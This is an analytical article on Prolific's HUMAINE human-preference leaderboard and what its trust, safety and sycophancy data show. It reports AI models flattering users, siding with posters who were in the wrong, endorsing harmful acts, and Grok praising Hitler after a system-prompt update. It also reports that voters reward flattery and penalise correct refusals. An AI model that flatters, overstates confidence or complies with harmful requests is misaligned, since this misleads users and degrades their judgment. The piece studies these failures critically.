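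In one of three further attempts, they had a language model read both conversations and predict the winner directly, sometimes with examples of the participant's past reasoning. That changed accuracy by about one point. In another, they searched without success for hidden blocs of voters.

In the third, which is the most instructive, the researchers showed a language model which answers people had chosen and asked it to explain the choices. They turned its explanations into features, such as whether an answer cited named sources or made a firm recommendation, and then had the answers scored for those features without revealing which ones people had chosen. Adding these scores made the predictions 1.4 points worse. The model's convincing explanations were rationalisations of choices it had already been shown.

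The ceiling almost matches the 65% of variance in the five verdicts that a single factor explains. This is probably a coincidence, though Prolific suggests it is "probably not". The 65% describes how closely one person's five verdicts agree with each other, which has no bearing on how well a conversation predicts them. If people picked a favourite at random and gave it all five verdicts, a single factor would explain nearly 100% of the variance, but nobody could predict their choices better than by tossing a coin.

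The meaning of the ceiling depends on how consistent people are. Prolific plans to measure this with a test–retest study, in which the same participants would judge the same comparisons twice. If they repeated their choice only 55% of the time, 66% would be the highest accuracy any predictor could achieve, and the remaining errors would come from participants' inconsistency. If they repeated it 90% of the time, a perfect predictor would be right at least 90% of the time, and Prolific's programs would be missing a great deal. People may remember their first answer, so the two sessions will need to be far enough apart.

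### Styles of judging

Prolific had more success studying how a person's five verdicts fit together. It calls a set of verdicts a "sweep" if they are nearly unanimous, a "focus" if more of them are ties, and a "flip" if they contradict each other. Sorting the sets more finely produced about 15 patterns.

People tended to repeat their patterns, though not strongly. Among the 9,681 participants with at least two comparisons, someone who had produced a pattern once was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to produce it again, even with different models and topics. If the 15 patterns were equally common, that would raise the probability of a repeat from about 7% to 18%. Prolific also sorted the 2,386 participants with five or more comparisons into types. The two largest were "Selective Reasoners", at about 40%, and "Decisive Sweepers", at about 27%.

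Some of this consistency may come from how people fill in forms rather than from the differences in thinking that the style names imply. A participant in a hurry who clicks the same column five times will look like a Decisive Sweeper every time. Prolific also reports that a model's share of wins can differ by 25 to 40 percentage points between judging styles, far more than between demographic groups. That comparison favours judging styles, because Prolific works them out from the votes themselves, whereas it knows a person's age before they vote. Prolific acknowledges that a style can't predict a judgment, only describe it.

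To get round this, Prolific is contacting HUMAINE participants again with established questionnaires on psychology, attitudes to AI, decision-making and taste. It aims to predict how readily people name a winner and which qualities they weigh most, but doesn't expect the answers to reveal which model someone will prefer. There is some reason to think that decisiveness is predictable. A person's voting history raises the accuracy of predicting ties from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

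Prolific has set a low bar for questionnaires, which need only beat the association of about 0.1 that demographics achieve. If that figure is a correlation, a questionnaire that reached 0.2 would pass easily and still leave 96% of the variation unexplained. A better target would be to beat voting history, since a long questionnaire is hardly worth the trouble if a few earlier votes are more informative.

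Neither study appears to have any published results. In November 2026, Prolific's *Leaderboards* page listed a leaderboard for model behaviour under pressure, a health evaluation and HUMAINE, but nothing from the psychology or test–retest work.

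## What human judgments can say about trust and safety

Petrova's case for human evaluation is partly about safety. According to the summary in the show notes of her Machine Learning Street Talk episode, she said that people now take sensitive matters such as mental health to chatbots with alarmingly little oversight, and that safety training is a "thin veneer" (the only words the notes put in quotation marks). At the July 2025 webinar, in Bhatia's paraphrase, she had argued that leaderboards should also cover human values, emotional intelligence and ethics. HUMAINE covers these only partly. It has one question on trust, ethics and safety, and Petrova and colleagues list empathy among the qualities it may miss.

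She is right that people ask chatbots about sensitive matters. Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations. But Bentley, of the mental-health company Spring Health, writes in a 2026 paper that there is no validated automated benchmark for whether chatbots are safe for people seeking psychological support.

Petrova's example of the thin veneer was Grok, xAI's chatbot. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI deleted the posts, as Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) confirms. xAI blamed a faulty system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message), not the language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. An update had restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16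 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* explains.

That explanation suits xAI, but it also supports Petrova's argument. If a few lines of instructions were enough to make the chatbot praise Hitler, its training can't have given it much resistance. Still, one scandal at one company is weak evidence of how thin the veneer is elsewhere.

The example is awkward for HUMAINE, though, because the show notes name the model as Grok 3. Two months after the scandal, Prolific's launch post reported that Grok 3 had a "small statistical edge" on trust, ethics and safety, while warning that the measure was noisy. Both can be true, because HUMAINE reached Grok 3 through OpenRouter with default settings, so participants weren't talking to the bot that xAI had set up on X. Questions about health or dinner are also unlikely to lead a model to praise Hitler.

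### Why most trust verdicts are ties

Participants named no winner on trust in 65% of comparisons, against 10% for the overall verdict. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that people find safety hard to judge in this kind of conversation. They favour the second explanation because open-ended chats don't consistently reveal these qualities.

HUMAINE's answer options don't show why a participant chose a tie on trust and safety. A tie could mean that both models seemed safe, that both seemed unsafe, that the issue never came up or that the participant couldn't tell. The question also combines reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so someone who found one model more reliable and the other more transparent might also choose a tie. A "this didn't come up" option would have made ties much easier to interpret.

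Some indirect evidence supports the second explanation. The votes in which trust contradicted the overall choice were concentrated in subjects such as health and law, which suggests that people do see differences when the subject calls for trust. A more direct test would compare the tie rates in, for example, medical and cooking conversations. Petrova and colleagues could run this test because they labelled every conversation by subject, but they report only the overall tie rate.

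They propose keeping the side-by-side format but choosing the situation in advance, for example a sensitive topic, an ethical boundary or a request for high-stakes advice. Prolific's newer evaluations of health and of behaviour under pressure look like steps in this direction. Choosing the situation would probably produce fewer ties, but it wouldn't make the remaining verdicts correct. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe to take together usually can't tell which of two confident answers is right.

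Bhatia's firmer conclusion from the same question, that trust "behaves nothing like task performance", goes too far. Bhatia's evidence is that models with identical task scores can rank up to seven places apart on trust. But seven is the largest gap among many pairs, and when most verdicts are ties, the models' scores are close together, so a few votes can move a model several places. In the pilot study, trust was more distinct than the other qualities but still correlated with general performance.

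### The "69% trust" headline

In December 2025 a VentureBeat headline credited Gemini 3 Pro with "69% trust", up from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the article, this means that Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on trust, ethics and safety 69% of the time across demographic subgroups, not that 69% of users trusted it, as the headline suggests.

Even that is ambiguous. The figure is probably an average of P(best), the probability that a model ranks first, over HUMAINE's 22 groups. It can't be a simple count of groups, because first place in 15 of them would be 68% and in 16 would be 73%, and no whole number of groups gives 16%.

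If a model has only one serious rival, a lead of half a standard error makes it 69% likely to be ahead. The models' probabilities of being first must also add up to 100%, so when several are close at the top, each gets a low figure however much people trust it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16% therefore doesn't mean that people distrusted it. If the tie rate stayed near 65%, most participants who compared Gemini 3 Pro with another model saw no difference in trust.

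VentureBeat also reports that users are "five times more likely" to choose the new model in blind comparisons, but someone probably mistook a ratio of first-place probabilities for a ratio of votes. The claim can't refer to the model's general win rate, since Gemini 2.5 Pro led the earlier board and no successor could win five times as often. If it refers to direct comparisons between the two Geminis, the newer one would win 83% of them, which is hard to believe when a gap of 16 places on the July 2026 board meant only a 57% chance of winning.

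The article adds that hiding the models' names separates "perceived trust from earned trust". Hiding the names removes the effect of Google's brand, but participants are still reporting perceived trust, and they can also trust a calm, well-organised answer that contains an invented statistic.

### How much flattery pays

Prolific's June 2026 report analyses 49,383 votes with a clear winner to find what kinds of answer win. It gives the results as odds ratios, which are one set of odds divided by another. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. If flattery has an odds ratio of 1.33, being one standard deviation more flattering than its rival multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.33.

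Prolific calculated each ratio twice, first with all the votes pooled and then adjusting for each model's overall strength. The percentages in the table show how each ratio would change an answer's chances if they were otherwise even.

| The answer has more… | All votes pooled | Allowing for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieves the user's goal) | 1.49 (60% chance of winning) | 1.28 (56%) |
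| Sycophancy | 1.33 (57%) | 1.12 (53%) |
| Length | 0.94 (48%) | 0.96 (49%) |

People reward substance more than flattery, and they don't reward length, but they slightly penalise honesty about uncertainty. An answer whose confidence better matches the evidence has an odds ratio of 0.91, which turns an even chance of winning into about 48%. This may be the most worrying number in the report for anyone interested in safety, because a doctor or lawyer who hedges appropriately would lose votes to one who doesn't.

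Prolific says that about 60% of the pooled sycophancy effect is an artefact caused by "weak models that happen to be sycophantic", which seems backwards. If weak models did most of the flattering, flattering answers would tend to lose, and pooling the votes would understate the reward for flattery. For the pooled figure to be higher, flattering answers must have come more often from models that win. Some of those models may win partly because they flatter, in which case adjusting for model strength also removes some of the real effect. The true figure could then be between 1.12 and 1.33.

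Either figure matters more in training than in a ranking. A reward model's input is the text of the answers, without the name of the language model that wrote them, so it can learn the whole pooled association. Training can then make a language model far more flattering than usual. If the association held at that extreme, an answer three standard deviations more flattering than its rival would win 70% of the time at the pooled ratio and 58% at the lower one. Some of this effect might be due to other qualities in the text that a good reward model could separate from flattery, but Prolific doesn't report training one to test this. Its warning about leaderboards is still sound. If every developer trained on such votes, all the models would become more flattering together, and a ranking would show no change.

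Prolific has found no sign of this so far. The correlation between a model's sycophancy and the date it joined the board was about 0.01. The podcast's show notes had suggested, without attributing the claim to either guest, that models were doing worse on personality, culture and sycophancy. Personality and culture were categories in the pilot, which tested six models only once and so couldn't have shown a trend.

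The report's headline is that the crowd rewards substance over flattery "2.5 to 1". The ratio compares two kinds of win. In the first, the more effective answer wins without extra length or flattery; in the second, a less effective answer wins that is longer or more flattering. The second kind has grown from 6.6% of contests towards 9%, while the first kind's lead over it has shrunk from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. These figures imply a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in 2025 but only about 1.7 to 1 in 2026. Prolific's explanation is that the models have become more alike in substance, so flattery and length decide more contests.

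### The taste board

Prolific has also built an experimental "taste board", which ranks models after subtracting the estimated advantage they get from flattery, length and unjustified confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 5th to 10th, and Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 9th to 6th. The correlation between the two boards is 0.99, so most models stay roughly where they were. Bhatia nonetheless presents it as an achievement that Claude Fable 5 stays 4th after the correction.

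The near-perfect correlation could mean that flattery hardly affects the ranking or that the correction misses most of the flattery. A language model read the conversations and scored them for sycophancy, substance and confidence. It may count ordinary warmth as flattery, and it scores substance by judging whether the user's goal was met, without checking the facts. Random scoring errors would also make the measured effects too small. Prolific calls the scores proxies and advises reading the shifts as signs of direction, not exact size. It has reason to be careful because a language model's explanations of people's votes failed Prolific's own blind test.

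A useful check would be to have people score a few thousand of the same answers for flattery, without seeing the votes, and compare their scores with the language model's. Prolific is unusually well placed to recruit the raters.

### People trust models that flatter them

Experiments by other researchers suggest that flattery affects trust as well as votes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested how often 11 language models endorse a user's actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. On a separate set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the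 time on average. So even if the models in HUMAINE are equally safe, they may not be very safe.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that challenged them. After eight turns, those who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they had been right (by about a point on a seven-point scale) and less willing to repair the relationship (by half a point). They also rated its answers higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

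Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised trust in the model's competence by 6 to 8% and trust in its integrity by 6 to 9% across this experiment and one with imagined conflicts. Participants often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". HUMAINE's trust question covers similar qualities, and Cheng's participants gave higher ratings to the model that left them with worse judgment.

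The experiments have limits. The researchers compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. The participants were all in the US. Each person also dealt with only one kind of answer, whereas HUMAINE's participants see two side by side and might notice that one is buttering them up. (The researchers are independent of Prolific, although Prolific includes the study in its library of research that used its participants.)

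People may prefer sycophantic answers even when they can see the alternatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, including a three-week study with a sample matched to the US census. When they offered a choice of response styles, most people chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. This is a problem for any preference ranking, however carefully its organisers recruit the voters.

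### How voters treat refusals

Voters can also penalise a model for behaving safely. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven collections of preference votes, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to pick out a few recurring differences between paired answers, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

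The largest effect in the Chatbot Arena data was that answers refusing the user's request won 31 percentage points less often. Some refusals deserve to lose because the request was harmless. But in the strongest examples, Movva and colleagues found that models had correctly declined toxic requests while their rivals often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the rivals. In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, annotators showed the opposite preference, and answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. Annotators also penalised expressions of uncertainty by 14 points, which fits Prolific's finding on calibrated answers.

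Movva and colleagues then tested a reward model trained on the arena's votes. It chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where random guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases, it scored 46.2%, and its other abilities didn't suffer. The same kind of correction changed the arena's ranking far more than the taste board changed HUMAINE. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

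This problem may affect HUMAINE less, since its participants mostly ask ordinary questions that no model would refuse. But Prolific's report gives no figure for refusals, and the targeted scenarios that Petrova and colleagues propose would produce many more. If participants in those scenarios vote like arena visitors, the most cautious model could rank last on trust because it rightly refused.

### Checking trust against the facts

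People's judgments about which model they trust are reasonable evidence of which one they will rely on. This matters for safety because bad advice does more harm when people believe it. But a model is most dangerous when people trust it more than they should, so these judgments need to be read alongside a separate measure of the quality of the advice.

Prolific could test how closely trust is related to reliability by planting errors. Participants would compare a correct answer with a version written in the same style but containing one serious mistake, such as a wrong dose. If they trusted the correct version more in 80% of the clear verdicts, HUMAINE's trust ranking would be some evidence of reliability. A figure near 50% would mean that the ranking provides no evidence about mistakes of that kind.

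Where participants can't recognise a mistake, experts have to set the standard. SIM-VAIL, a system from the University of Oxford, examines how chatbots behave over whole mental-health conversations, because some risks build up too gradually to show in a single reply. Its automated assessments agreed substantially with clinicians' assessments of the same conversations. The HUMAINE paper reports no comparable check of its trust verdicts against expert opinion.

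Even perfect judges can't mark down rare failures they never see. The models in the paper averaged about 1,700 conversations each. If a model did something disastrous once in every 10,000 conversations, there would be an 84% chance that it never happened during the study. If a million users then had one conversation each with that model, it would happen about 100 times.
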